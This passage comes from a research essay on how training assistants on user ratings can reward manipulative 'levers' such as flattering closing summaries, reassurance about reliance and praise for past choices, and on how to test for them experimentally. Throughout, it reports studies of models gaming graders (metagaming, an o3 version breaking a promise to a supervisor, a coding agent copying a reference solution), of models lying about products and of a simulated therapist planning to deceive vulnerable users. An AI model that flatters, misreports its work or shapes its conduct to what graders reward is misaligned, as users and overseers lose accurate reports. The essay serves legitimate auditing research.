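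Training can make summaries more flattering in this gradual way, because each step from "the list looks good" to "a fully verified membership system" may earn a slightly higher rating than the last. It probably can't gradually increase the effort demanded of users. If small demands don't raise ratings, just as the mild initiation didn't in Aronson and Mills's experiment, training would have to go straight to severe ones.

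A lever doesn't have to work on most users either. Suppose telling people to stop worrying raises ratings by 0.5 among 2% of users and lowers them by 0.1 among the rest (invented figures again). An assistant that says it to everyone loses 0.088 on average, so training discourages it. An assistant that can recognise the 2% can say it only to them and avoid lowering the other ratings, and this kind of targeting emerged in the simulated therapy sessions. The condition should therefore be that a lever works on average or works on users the assistant can identify.

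Users' ratings are riskier to train on than paid annotators' ratings because users reveal a lot about themselves in the conversation they rate, so a model could learn tricks that work on particular kinds of users. Williams and colleagues point out that a model usually knows nothing about the annotator who will judge it, so it can learn only tricks that work on annotators in general.

### Whether another reward would object

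Developers can try to add rewards that oppose a lever, so that using it no longer raises the model's total reward. Williams and colleagues mixed standard safety data into the training of their simulated therapist, up to 75% of the total. This reduced the harmful behaviour only a little, although the model did better on safety tests. The added examples probably taught it how to respond to other kinds of request, but didn't stop it from giving bad advice to the users who rewarded it for doing so.

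Many developers also have a second model judge the replies. Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026) report in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* that such a judge can miss faults a user would notice. They took good answers and had a model plant an error in each, for example by removing the condition from a database command so that it deleted every account instead of only the inactive ones. Another model then revised each answer twice, once with a user's feedback and once without.

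In the most informative cases, only the revision with feedback fixed the error. When a strong model had written both revisions for planted errors, the judge preferred the correct one just 54.6% of the time. With complaints from real conversations, the figure was 34% for the strong model's revisions and 54% for a weaker model's. The judge could also declare a tie, so it didn't necessarily choose the worse answer in the remaining cases. The labels for the real conversations also agreed poorly with a human's, so the planted errors are better evidence.

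Don-Yehiya and colleagues found that judges tended to favour general improvements in style over the specific fix. None of their examples was a closing summary, but an overstated summary also combines good style with a fault that only the user may know about. A judge that can open the spreadsheet will catch more of these faults than a judge that reads only the conversation.

### The five levers compared

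Training reinforces sentences that users like, whatever their reason for liking them. "Good choice moving your glossaries over" could raise a rating by reducing the translator's dissonance or simply because people enjoy praise, and the reward would be the same. The comparison below is therefore of the conduct typical of each lever. No experiment has trained a model on all five levers, so their order is a judgment based on the conditions and the evidence about each effect.

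| Lever and typical conduct | Does it already appear? | Does it raise the score in time? | On whom would it work? | Do other rewards oppose it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closing summary: a flattering final report | Often | Yes | Users who can't easily check the work | Only where a check exposes a falsehood |
| Reassurance: telling a worried user that reliance is fine | Often, but few users raise the worry | Probably | Worried users, who identify themselves | In the clearest cases |
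| Dissonance: praising a past choice | Often, in short phrases | Probably, as flattery | Users who made a choice, or think they did | Seldom |
| Self-perception: asking for praise | Sometimes | Perhaps for a session, hardly for a message | Users without a firm opinion | Seldom |
| Effort: adding needless steps | Sometimes | Usually lowers it | Unclear | Yes, if they reward finishing the task |

The flattering summary ranks first because it meets every condition. Assistants already write many final reports, so there are many sessions with and without flattery to compare during training. The simulated booking assistant shows how extreme this can become when the user can't see the failure. Closing remarks can also become more common even when they do little for users, as Meta's goodbyes did.

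Reassurance comes second, but for a different reason from the one the formula first suggests. The push has to include the share of sessions, q, in which the occasion arises:

q × p(1 − p)d.

If one session in a thousand contains a worry about reliance, and the assistant reassures the user half the time for a gain of 0.1, the push is 0.001 × 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.000025. That is about an eighth of the push towards the detour. An assistant would learn reassurance very slowly if it had to learn from these sessions alone.

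Users bring assistants plans, essays, quarrels and opinions, and a model that learns to approve of all these will probably approve of users' reliance on it too. Other habits have spread between tasks in this way. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 reports that some training tasks accidentally rewarded the model for guessing login credentials, and the habit carried over to other computer tasks. The harmful habits in the simulated-user study also carried over, often to different kinds of conversation. If approval spreads as easily, an assistant could learn to reassure dependent users even if its developer never trained it on their ratings.

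Training is more likely to find praise for a past choice than dissonance theory alone would suggest. The theory's version of this lever relies on users coming to defend a decision, which may take weeks to affect a rating and depends on effects that were weak or inconsistent in large replications. But assistants already say "great choice", and flattery takes effect at once, so training can reinforce the remark even if dissonance plays no part. Training is much less likely to make assistants ask the translator to explain why she switched, because the question interrupts her work and assistants seldom ask it now.

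Whether training would find requests for praise depends heavily on whether users rate single messages or whole sessions. When users rate single messages, they rate a question like "What's been most helpful so far?" before answering it, so the rating can't reflect any effect that answering has on their opinion. A session rating could reflect that effect, but the largest experiment with praise questions found almost no change in ratings. Repeating a user's thanks back to them fits easily into a closing message, so this form could spread along with flattering summaries.

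Training is least likely to find needless steps, because they immediately take up the user's time, lowered immediate satisfaction in the one relevant trial, and conflict with any reward for finishing the job. But a statement about effort, such as "I went through every page carefully", takes only a second to read, and training could strengthen it almost as easily as any other line in a final report.

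### Longer ratings, memory and later surveys

Rating a whole session instead of a message gives delayed effects time to affect the score. The cook can answer the request for praise, and the charity worker can forget her irritation at the questions once she sees the draft. It also makes learning harder, because one score for a forty-message session doesn't show which messages raised or lowered it, and the same amount of use produces far fewer scores.

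Williams and colleagues ran into this problem when they tried to train over up to ten steps of a conversation. Training was unstable and didn't notably increase harmful behaviour compared with training over one or two steps. They attribute this to their method and expect manipulation to become more effective as methods for long tasks improve. Their experiments date from 2024 and used small models, so they provide little evidence about what a leading developer could do now.

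An assistant needs memory across sessions to praise a decision the user made last month or remind them how much they liked the second week's menu. Memory should therefore raise p for dissonance and self-perception, though it barely changed satisfaction in the diary study. It may matter more by helping the assistant recognise what kind of user it is talking to. A user who sounds independent tonight may have said last week that they feel lost without the assistant, and a model with access to that conversation can treat them accordingly.

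A survey several weeks later would change the ranking of these levers again. Closing summaries should raise ratings less, since users may have found the errors in a false one by then. Reassurance would raise them more if the survey includes questions about reliance, and effort might too if users have forgotten how much trouble it was.

Later surveys are also more useful for choosing between versions than for training directly. Cursor can replace its model several times a day, so an answer that arrives after a month concerns a model that users no longer have. When a developer compares two versions, a lever contributes

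(p₂ − p₁)d

to the difference in their average scores. Using the earlier invented figures, a version that flatters in 80% of its summaries instead of 30% gains 0.025. One that adds detours in 4% of sessions instead of 2% gains 0.0002, which no survey would detect. Choosing the higher-scoring version therefore also favours habits that are already common.

### Letting raters see what happened next

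If early ratings reward promises, a developer could show raters the results before they rate. Real results may take months, so *RLHS* (reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation; Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) simulated them.

The main setting was an online shop. The assistant could see the price and eight features of each of three products, while a simulated customer had to ask about them. The customer wanted a particular feature and could buy one product or none. Buying nothing scored 0, and buying a product without the feature scored −1. Buying a product with the feature scored the lowest price among such products divided by the price paid, so the cheapest one scored 1.

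When the simulated customer rated the assistant right after the conversation, training raised satisfaction but pushed the true value of the purchases below zero. The assistant learned to claim that televisions had 8K resolution when they didn't. When the customer learned how the purchase had turned out before giving the rating, training raised both satisfaction and true value.

The method works because it removes the assistant's influence over the predicted result. Before buying, a customer judges a purchase by an expected value,

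b × (value if suitable) + (1 − b) × (value if unsuitable),

where b is their belief that the product is suitable. Suppose a false claim raises b to 0.9 for a television that would be the best deal if it were suitable. The purchase then seems to be worth 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (−1) = 0.8. Hindsight replaces b with a probability from a simulator that hasn't read the conversation. A poor simulator might give this television a 30% chance of being suitable, for a value of −0.4. That is wrong, since the true value is −1, but the assistant can't improve it by lying. It does better if the customer buys nothing.

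Liang and colleagues then tested two trained models on 200 people, who shopped for products that met an assigned requirement. Participants rated the service before and after learning whether their purchase was suitable. Buyers could then keep the product or return it. The averages were as follows.

| | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on hindsight ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate rating (1–5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
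| Rating after the outcome (1–5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True value of the decision | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 0.64 | 0.23 |

The two models received about the same immediate ratings, even though one led people to much worse decisions. This is direct evidence that real people can fail to tell good help from bad at the moment when most products ask for a rating. The study covered only ten shopping scenarios with prewritten replies, so its 200 participants don't amount to 200 independent conversations. But the differences are probably too large to come only from an unlucky choice of scenarios.

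Hindsight is a good remedy for false or exaggerated claims about results. The rowing club's secretary would rate "ready to send" differently after watching the mail merge fail. Hindsight should also weaken the effect of reassurance when the simulation includes the later harm, such as the teacher's struggle to answer a parent unaided. But a simulator can show only what its designers thought to include, and few would think of a gradual loss of skill. The shop also had a table of correct answers, whereas a simulator for advice about a novel or a career might have to rely on the conversation itself. The assistant's claims could then influence the predicted result.

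Knowing the outcome does not correct the user's memory of where they started or their standard of comparison. Someone who sees that the merged list works may still believe that their original records were "a chaotic mess". In Liang and colleagues' method, raters consider the conversation as well as the outcome, so a warm goodbye can still affect their answer.

If training waited for real outcomes instead of simulating them, it could find levers that simulation avoids. A customer who has owned a disappointing television for three months has had time to forget the sales conversation and find reasons for keeping the purchase, so cognitive dissonance could raise the rating. The human study shows no sign of this, since ratings of the misleading model fell by more than a point once people knew the outcome. But participants waited only minutes, were assigned a requirement, and could return the product,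 so they had little reason to defend the purchase.

### Discovery by reasoning

A model that can reason about its rater could find a lever without trial and error. Language models' training text includes psychology textbooks and guides to customer surveys. A model could in principle infer that a survey is coming, apply the finding that endings count for more, and write the ending to raise its rating. It could also adapt immediately to a new survey question about reliance, whereas trial and error would need thousands of new ratings.

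Several studies published in 2026 show models taking into account how they will be scored. OpenAI's *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* calls the broad category "metagaming", meaning reasoning about rewards, grading and oversight that lie outside the task as described. Such reasoning increased during part of the training of o3, a 2025 model, before it had any safety training. It also increased in a test where the reasoning stayed about the same length, so longer reasoning alone doesn't explain the increase.

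A model mentioning something in its reasoning doesn't prove that it affected what the model did. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) looked for an effect by changing what models believed about their grader, the system that scores their answers in training. They trained two copies of the same model on thousands of invented articles, memos and transcripts. In one copy's documents, the grader rewarded finishing the task at all costs while OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty, and in the other's, these preferences were swapped.

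Each copy then had to promise a supervisor that it wouldn't use a certain editing tool, which it needed to finish a coding task. Copies of o3 from late in this training broke the promise 87% of the time if they believed the grader rewarded completion, and 9% of the time if they believed it rewarded honesty. For copies from early in training, the figures were 40% and 24%. The late model broke the promise at close to the 87% rate before it saw any documents, so the documents mostly made it more honest. Its honesty still depended heavily on what it thought would score well.

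The researchers repeated the method with harmless choices, such as single or double quotation marks in code. Across 14 sets of coding tasks, later versions of o3 increasingly followed the grader's supposed preferences over those of users or OpenAI's leadership. The model's choices in conflicts that didn't involve the grader changed much less, which suggests that training had made it more responsive to graders in particular.

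There is similar evidence from other models in coding. Højmark and colleagues describe work by Anthropic on Claude Fable 5, whose internal activity differed between training tasks that were easier and harder to cheat on. Suppressing the model's internal representation of the grader changed its behaviour and lowered its reward in training, so the representation contributed to both. In the system card for Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic describes a coding agent that copied from a reference solution it had found. A tool that translates internal activity into words produced a phrase about making the choice look like good engineering. Anthropic warns that this tool can invent things, so the phrase is only suggestive.

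The finding closest to the levers comes second-hand, from a vendor's summary of the Fable 5 system card (Digital Applied, 2026). About 24% of training episodes in coding tasks with a high risk of cheating reportedly showed hidden awareness of being graded, and in 6% of episodes the model actively exploited it. The awareness affected how the model presented its work, through hedging, phrases like "as you asked" and displays of openness, but did not change the code. A model's closing summary is entirely presentation, so an auditor should expect this kind of conduct from a model that writes for its rater.

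### How far that evidence reaches

Nearly all the evidence that models reason about graders comes from coding or from tests that resemble training tasks. Højmark and colleagues say that a model might do so in those settings but use rules of thumb about satisfying users in ordinary chat. Anthropic likewise found that one of its models expressed more awareness of being graded in agentic coding than in tasks designed to train good behaviour. This awareness doesn't always lead to cheating, since the same model successfully cheated in training about as rarely as any recent Claude.

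The o3 results also come from versions without safety training. In one test, explicit metagaming fell from 54.9% of samples late in that training to 2.7% in the released model, but in another it fell only from 62.1% to 58.3%. OpenAI can't yet tell whether the larger drop means the model stopped metagaming or only stopped writing it down. In real use, reviewers confirmed metagaming in about 0.03% of sampled ChatGPT turns and 0.01% of sampled internal conversations with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. One critic, in *models may behave differently in graded episodes a tirade*, doubts that the published transcripts show metagaming at all. That objection applies less to the experiments that changed the model's beliefs and measured its behavior.

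To check their method for identifying whom a model favours, Højmark and colleagues tested it on models trained to favour a known party. It mostly identified the right party, but the model trained to please users seemed to favour the grader slightly in three of four sets of tasks. The researchers think that model had learned its role poorly. Whether or not they are right, the method is less proven for users than for automated graders, and users' opinions matter most when ratings are the reward.

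The simulated therapist from Williams and colleagues comes closer to reasoning about a person who gives ratings. When the researchers let the trained model write private notes before replying, the notes often contained plans to manipulate or deceive vulnerable users. These plans were nearly always described as being for the users' own good, and rarely came with a harmful motive. The model had never written such notes in training, so these may have been justifications for a habit it had already learned by trial and error.

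None of these studies found a model using the peak-end rule or dissonance to get a better score from a user. They show that models can act on beliefs about what will score well, which deliberate use of a lever would require. The model would also need correct beliefs about what works on people. Textbooks could mislead it, because the one-dollar lie experiment is far more famous than the 39-laboratory replication that found no effect of choice.

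A model's reasoning can also help trial and error find a lever. Suppose a lever appears in one session in 10,000, and a model that reasons about its rater starts trying it in one session in 50. The factor p(1 − p) rises from 0.0001 to 0.0196, so training's push towards the lever becomes about 200 times stronger if the lever raises ratings. Reasoning could therefore introduce even the rarer levers, such as asking users to defend a past choice, but training wouldn't reinforce needless steps if users still marked them down.

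## How to test an assistant for a lever

Transcripts can show whether an assistant has a flattering habit, but only an experiment can show whether the habit raises ratings when the help stays the same.

### Start with the question, then search the transcripts

The wording and timing of a rating question limit which levers could affect the answer. A thumbs-up on a message can't reward anything the assistant does later, whereas closing summaries, requests for praise and the memory of effort could all affect a session rating. A monthly question about reliance is most easily influenced by reassurance and by remarks that defend past choices. A tester who can run only one experiment should probably test flattering closing summaries, which seem the easiest lever for a model to learn in training.

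The tester can then compare transcripts from before and after the assistant's training on user feedback, looking for signs of each lever on the list. Users' requests change from month to month, so it is better to give both versions the same requests than to compare ordinary traffic. The people labelling the transcripts shouldn't know which version each one came from. If they found overstated closing summaries in 60 of 500 sessions (12%) with the old version and 95 of 500 (19%) with the new one, the rise would be too large to put down to chance.

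Even if a lever becomes more common after training on users' ratings, the ratings might not have caused the increase, because developers usually change several things between versions. In Meta's character model, emojis became more common even when the reward model's input didn't include them. The best comparison is with a version that went through the same training without users' ratings. Only the developer can make one, so an outside auditor may have to compare the versions from before and after the ratings were used.

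### Freeze the session and vary the ending

In the core experiment, people work with the assistant as usual and click a button when they have finished. The software locks the conversation and any files, then randomly picks one of three endings: no summary, an accurate summary or a flattering one. Users answer the rating question next. The ending can't influence anything the user or the assistant did during the session, because the software picks it after the session is over.

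A separate model should write both summaries for every session, whichever ending the user will see, and a person should check the accurate one against the work. With enough users, the sessions in the three groups will be equally good on average. If the flattering summary gets higher ratings than the accurate one, better help can't explain the difference, because the accurate summary is more useful. Comparisons with the group that got no summary are harder to interpret, because an accurate summary also helps the user a little.

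This experiment measures how users respond to flattery, whether or not the assistant flatters them in practice. A fourth group could see the closing message the assistant would normally write, which would show how much its current behavior adds to users' evaluations. The same design works for reassurance about reliance or praise for a past choice, because the software can add either to the last message.

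The closest existing experiment is in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (2025). In it, 1,161 people chatted with an AI companion for 15 minutes and then sent a ready-made goodbye, which the software answered with one of six replies chosen at random. People who got a polite farewell sent 0.23 further messages on average, while those who got "before you go, I want to say one more thing" sent 3.60. The groups were treated the same until the reply, so the reply must have caused the gap. However, the experiment measured how long people stayed, and nobody rated the session as a whole.

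The two summaries should differ in only one respect. Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, had 200 people discuss policy questions with one of four versions of the same model. Those whose version was instructed to put accuracy before agreement rated their satisfaction at 3.76 out of 5, compared with 4.41 among those whose version had no special instructions. But the instructions also changed the model's warmth and tone, so Naveed and Fain can't tell whether people disliked the disagreement or the way the model expressed it.

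A tester can avoid this by giving both summaries the same length, layout and friendliness, and changing only the claims. To study warmth as well, the tester can write four summaries: accurate and warm, accurate and plain, overstated and warm, and overstated and plain. Every participant then counts towards both comparisons.

The analysis should also test for a drop in ratings, not only a rise. In *Socially Fluent, Socially Awkward* (2026), 386 people read a scripted conversation between a customer and an AI service agent. Friendly small talk from the agent lowered average satisfaction from 5.79 to 4.91, though this may not hold for people who have the conversation themselves.

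### Effort and early praise need a different design

The user's effort has to come before the result, so the software can't add it after the session. Instead, the assistant can prepare a document before the software assigns anyone to a group. One group then answers four needless questions before receiving it, a second waits for the same length of time, and a third gets it at once. The assistant ignores the answers, so all three groups receive equally good documents. If the first group gives higher ratings than the second, effort is probably the reason. The difference in ratings between the second and third groups shows the effect of delay.

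Some people will quit during the questions, and those who stay will be more patient, so the tester should follow up with everyone in each group, including those who quit. Otherwise the test will have the same weakness as the one-dollar lie experiment, in which Festinger and Carlsmith dropped students who had resisted.

To test whether prompting early praise raises later ratings, the software can interrupt users halfway through the session. It asks some what has been most helpful so far and others a neutral question, such as whether they are ready to continue. It then hides the exchange from the model so that the answer can't improve the help. A question that invites complaints would make a poor comparison, because ignoring the complaints would annoy users and acting on them would improve the work.

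The second half of the session can still differ between the groups. Someone who has just praised the assistant may give it clearer instructions or check its work less carefully. The tester needs to compare the finished work as well as the ratings.

### Who gives the ratings, and when

Simulated users cost little, so they can help a tester decide which endings to try on people. Wang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Personalized Turn-Level User Conversation Satisfaction Benchmark*, keep a real conversation fixed, replace one reply and have a language model predict how satisfied that user would be. The predictions correlated at 0.36 with real users' ratings of 6,474 replies, accounting for about 13% of the variation. Models without the user's past ratings reached 0.21 at best. Wang and colleagues recommend the method for screening but say it can't replace studies with people. The method also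 covers only one reply, so it can't show how a remark affects the rest of a session.

The tester should collect ratings at the same point as the real product does, since the developer uses scores from that point. A second rating a week later shows whether the effect lasts. But people may repeat their first answer, so the tester should ask a random subset of each group only for the later rating.

Moment-by-moment ratings are useful in tests of effort and early praise, where the experience differs between groups. The tester could have users move a slider as they work, as Fredrickson and Kahneman's students did while watching film clips. Using the slider can change the final rating, because people may notice faults they would have ignored or base their overall opinion on the numbers they have given. The tester can detect this effect by giving the slider to a random half of the users and comparing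 the two halves' final ratings. The test of closing summaries doesn't need a slider, because the software assigns the endings after the session is over.

### Checking ratings against the result

The tester also needs a measure of the result that doesn't depend on anyone's opinion of the assistant. *Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026) proposes a blind audit, where someone inspects the finished work without knowing how the user produced it and counts anything its owner would send back. To test a closing summary, the tester should have the work audited when the session freezes and again after the user has finished with it. The files are equally good in every group at the first audit, but by the second, people who read "fully verified" may have skipped the checks that would have caught an error.

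Lijo found this pattern in an AI model that reviewed briefs containing nine financial figures. When the instructions overstated the drafts' reliability tenfold, the model checked seven fewer figures and let a wrong figure through in 22.5% of the briefs. When the instructions gave the true error rate, it let none through. This was one model following explicit instructions about costs, so people may react less sharply.

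Naveed and Fain measured results by having a model grade emails without being told which version of the assistant had given the feedback. The final emails were about equally good with all four versions. However, the satisfaction scores came from the policy discussions, which had different participants. A test for a lever should collect the rating and the result from the same people.

A trial with programmers shows how far people's impressions can be from the measured result. In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) recruited 16 programmers through METR, a research group that evaluates AI models. The programmers listed 246 real tasks from projects they had worked on for five years on average, and a simulated coin flip decided whether they could use AI for each one. They expected AI to cut their time by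 24%, and after the study they believed it had cut their time by 20%. Tasks actually took 19% longer with AI (95% confidence interval 2% to 39%).

The programmers had reported their own working time on each task, so their overall impression contradicted their records. This can be explained without a lever, because they expected a large gain before the study began and estimated a slightly smaller one afterward.

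The size of the slowdown is less certain than the error in people's estimates, and METR (2025) considered that error a more robust finding than the slowdown itself. Using the same data, Lijo gets a slowdown of 19% or 24%, depending on the type of average, and 34% without correcting for a chance difference between the groups. AI could have helped on anywhere from 3% to 82% of the tasks, because nobody did the same task both with and without it. A programmer who remembered AI saving an afternoon may therefore have been right.

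People may overestimate how much time AI saves because working with it feels easier. In *Cognitive offloading and the speedup illusion in human-AI interaction* (Yu, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), 836 people did short tasks alone or with a chatbot. The chatbot saved no time overall, but people who used it rated the tasks 0.61 points less effortful on a seven-point scale. Another 401 people, who only predicted how long the tasks would take, expected AI to save more than a minute. Experience with AI may not correct this error. In *The efficiency-gain illusion* (2026), people who had just used AI were more likely than others to believe that it made such tasks faster.

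The error doesn't always favour the assistant. *Quantifying the Expectation-Realisation Gap for Agentic AI Systems* (2026) describes a trial of GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant, in which programmers finished a set task 56% faster and thought they had gained about 35%. A tester therefore can't correct ratings by subtracting a fixed amount. A gap between ratings and results shows that a lever is at work only if the gap grows when the tester adds the lever.

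### What went wrong in the follow-up

METR began a second trial in August 2025 with newer tools, 57 programmers and more than 800 tasks. The results, published in February (METR, 2026), suggested that AI saved time, but they were also consistent with no change. Tasks took 18% less time with AI for the ten programmers who returned from the first trial (range 38% less to 9% more) and 4% less for the 47 new ones (range 15% less to 9% more).

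METR considers these figures unreliable and thinks the real gain was probably larger. Many programmers no longer wanted to do half their work without AI, and some refused to take part. The pay had also dropped from $150 to $50 an hour. Between 30% and 50% of participants said they had kept some tasks out of the study because they didn't want to do them without AI. One participant completed none of the tasks randomly assigned to be done without AI.

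METR has since tried giving everyone the same task. Its *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot in which participants had eight hours to make a training program run faster, using either Claude Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight. Nobody had to work without AI, which removes the main reason people had for not taking part.

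Self-reports are still much cheaper than trials. When METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers, the median respondent said AI made them three times as fast. METR's own staff gave the lowest estimates of how much AI added to the value of their work, perhaps because they knew about the first trial.

A frozen session avoids much of the trouble in METR's follow-up because users do their ordinary work and can't hold back a task to avoid an ending that the software hasn't chosen yet. But users can still skip the survey. If the flattering ending leads dissatisfied users to close the window without answering, approval will rise among those who do answer. The tester should compare response rates between the groups, or pay participants so that nearly everyone answers.

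### How many people, and what the answer means

Suppose 60% of users say a session was helpful, and the developer wants to detect a rise to 64%. The usual standards are a 5% risk of a false alarm when there is no effect, and 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting the effect if it is real. The number of people needed in each group is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²,

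where p₁ and p₂ are the two approval rates, and 1.96 and 0.84 are the values that correspond to those standards. This gives

n = 7.84 × (0.24 + 0.2304) / 0.0016 ≈ 2,300.

Three groups need about 6,900 ratings in total. If one user in 20 answers the survey, collecting them takes 138,000 sessions. Detecting an effect of two points instead of four would roughly quadruple both numbers. An effect as large as that of the gentler colonoscopy ending, about 0.2 standard deviations, would take only about 390 people per group on a finer rating scale.

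With 2,300 people per group, the difference between any two groups has a margin of error of about 2.8 percentage points. Here are three invented outcomes.

| | No summary | Accurate summary | Flattering summary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome A | 60% | 61% | 66% |
| Outcome B | 60% | 65% | 66% |
| Outcome C | 60% | 55% | 60% |

Outcome A is good evidence of a lever because ratings were five points higher with the flattering summary than with the accurate one, even though the sessions were equally good. If the tester matched the two summaries for warmth and length, the overstated claims must have produced the difference.

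In outcome B, having a summary raised approval, but flattery added no more than chance could explain, though an effect of up to almost four points remains possible. The rise from the accurate summary may be deserved, since the summary could have reminded people of help they had forgotten or given them a useful list of things to do. It could also come from ending on a pleasant message. The blind audit can help distinguish these explanations. If the summary raises ratings after good work and lowers them after bad work, people are using the information. If it raises them just as much after bad work, the pleasant ending is the more likely cause.

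In outcome C, approval fell by five points when users learned what had gone wrong, so many of the others were probably approving of work whose faults they hadn't noticed, and the flattering summary left them unaware. A developer who compared only the flattering summary with no summary would see no sign of this. The accurate summary may instead have put people in a worse mood by ending on chores. The tester could check this by moving the chores to the top and running the comparison again.

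Before collecting any data, the tester should name the main comparison, which here should be the flattering ending with the accurate one. Three groups allow three comparisons, and picking the most striking one afterwards makes a false positive more likely. Software should also assign each person to one ending for the whole test, because 2,300 ratings from 300 people carry less information than 2,300 ratings from 2,300 people.

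### Ways to miss a lever that is there

A single session may be too short to show a lever's effect. A comforting remark about reliance might change someone's survey answers only after the assistant has repeated it every evening for a month. To test this, the tester has to assign people to different versions of the assistant for several weeks. Their sessions will then become less alike, so the tester loses the frozen session and depends more heavily on the audit. In a second experiment in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, the teasing reply worked equally well after 5 minutes of chat and after 15, but this is weak evidence about levers that need weeks to work.

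Users may also notice the manipulation and resent it. In the same paper, people read different replies to a goodbye and rated how likely they would be to stop using the app, from 0 to 100. A reply in which the chatbot grabbed the user by the arm scored 73.8, compared with 45.6 for a neutral one. The teasing reply scored 43.0, no detectable difference from neutral, although people rated it as more manipulative. Testers who try only the crudest version of a lever could therefore conclude that it backfires and miss a milder version that works. They can avoid this by taking the flattering text from the assistant's real transcripts and by asking participants at the end what they thought the study was about.

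Participants also talk to each other. One participant in the companion study posted a screenshot on Reddit, where others called the chatbot "clingy" and "possessive". If a post like that appears while a test is still running, later participants may know what to look for.

Simulated users can miss a lever because they lack the human weakness it depends on. A language model playing the secretary of the rowing club has the whole conversation in front of it when it gives its rating, so the assistant can't use a summary to exploit forgetting. The model also hasn't spent evenings on the work, so it has no effort to justify. The tester could hide the middle of the transcript to imitate forgetting, but would then be deciding in advance how much people forget. So a null result with simulated users is a weak reason to skip the test with people.

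Finally, an assistant may influence users without changing their ratings. *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (2026) studied chatbots that tried to steer people towards particular books. People's confidence that their chosen book suited them didn't differ detectably between the conditions. A tester therefore shouldn't treat steady ratings as proof that the assistant treated users well, although the steering doesn't count as a lever because it didn't detectably raise the rating.

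### Consent and debriefing

People who know that a study is about flattery will look out for it, so the consent form can't reveal everything. It can still truthfully say that participants will work with an AI model, that the study compares different ways of ending a session, and that some messages may be inaccurate and the researchers will correct them later. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025) told participants beforehand that they might talk to an AI model, and debriefed them at the end.

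In a test of closing summaries, the debriefing should tell people which ending they saw, correct every false claim and give them the accurate summary. They should also be able to withdraw their data. *Tailored to you* (2026), which ran over several sessions, sent a debriefing to everyone who had finished at least one and told each person which version of the chatbot they had used. Debriefing people who leave early is especially important in a test of summaries, because they may keep using work they wrongly believe is finished.

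To find out whether flattery still raises ratings after a week, the tester would have to leave the false claims uncorrected for that week. That may be acceptable for a practice task that nobody needs, but not for the rowing club, where 11 members could miss their letter about fees. With real work, the tester can correct the claims right after the first rating, then ask for another a week later to see whether the user's opinion is still inflated.

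Companies routinely compare versions of a product without asking each customer, and comparing two honest endings this way carries little risk. Giving customers summaries that the company knows to be false could harm them. Paid volunteers doing practice tasks are a better choice for that test, even though they care less about the result and may respond less strongly to praise for it. Naveed and Fain took a similar approach. They got approval from an ethics board, paid participants about $20 an hour, and kept the conversations to topics they judged harmless.
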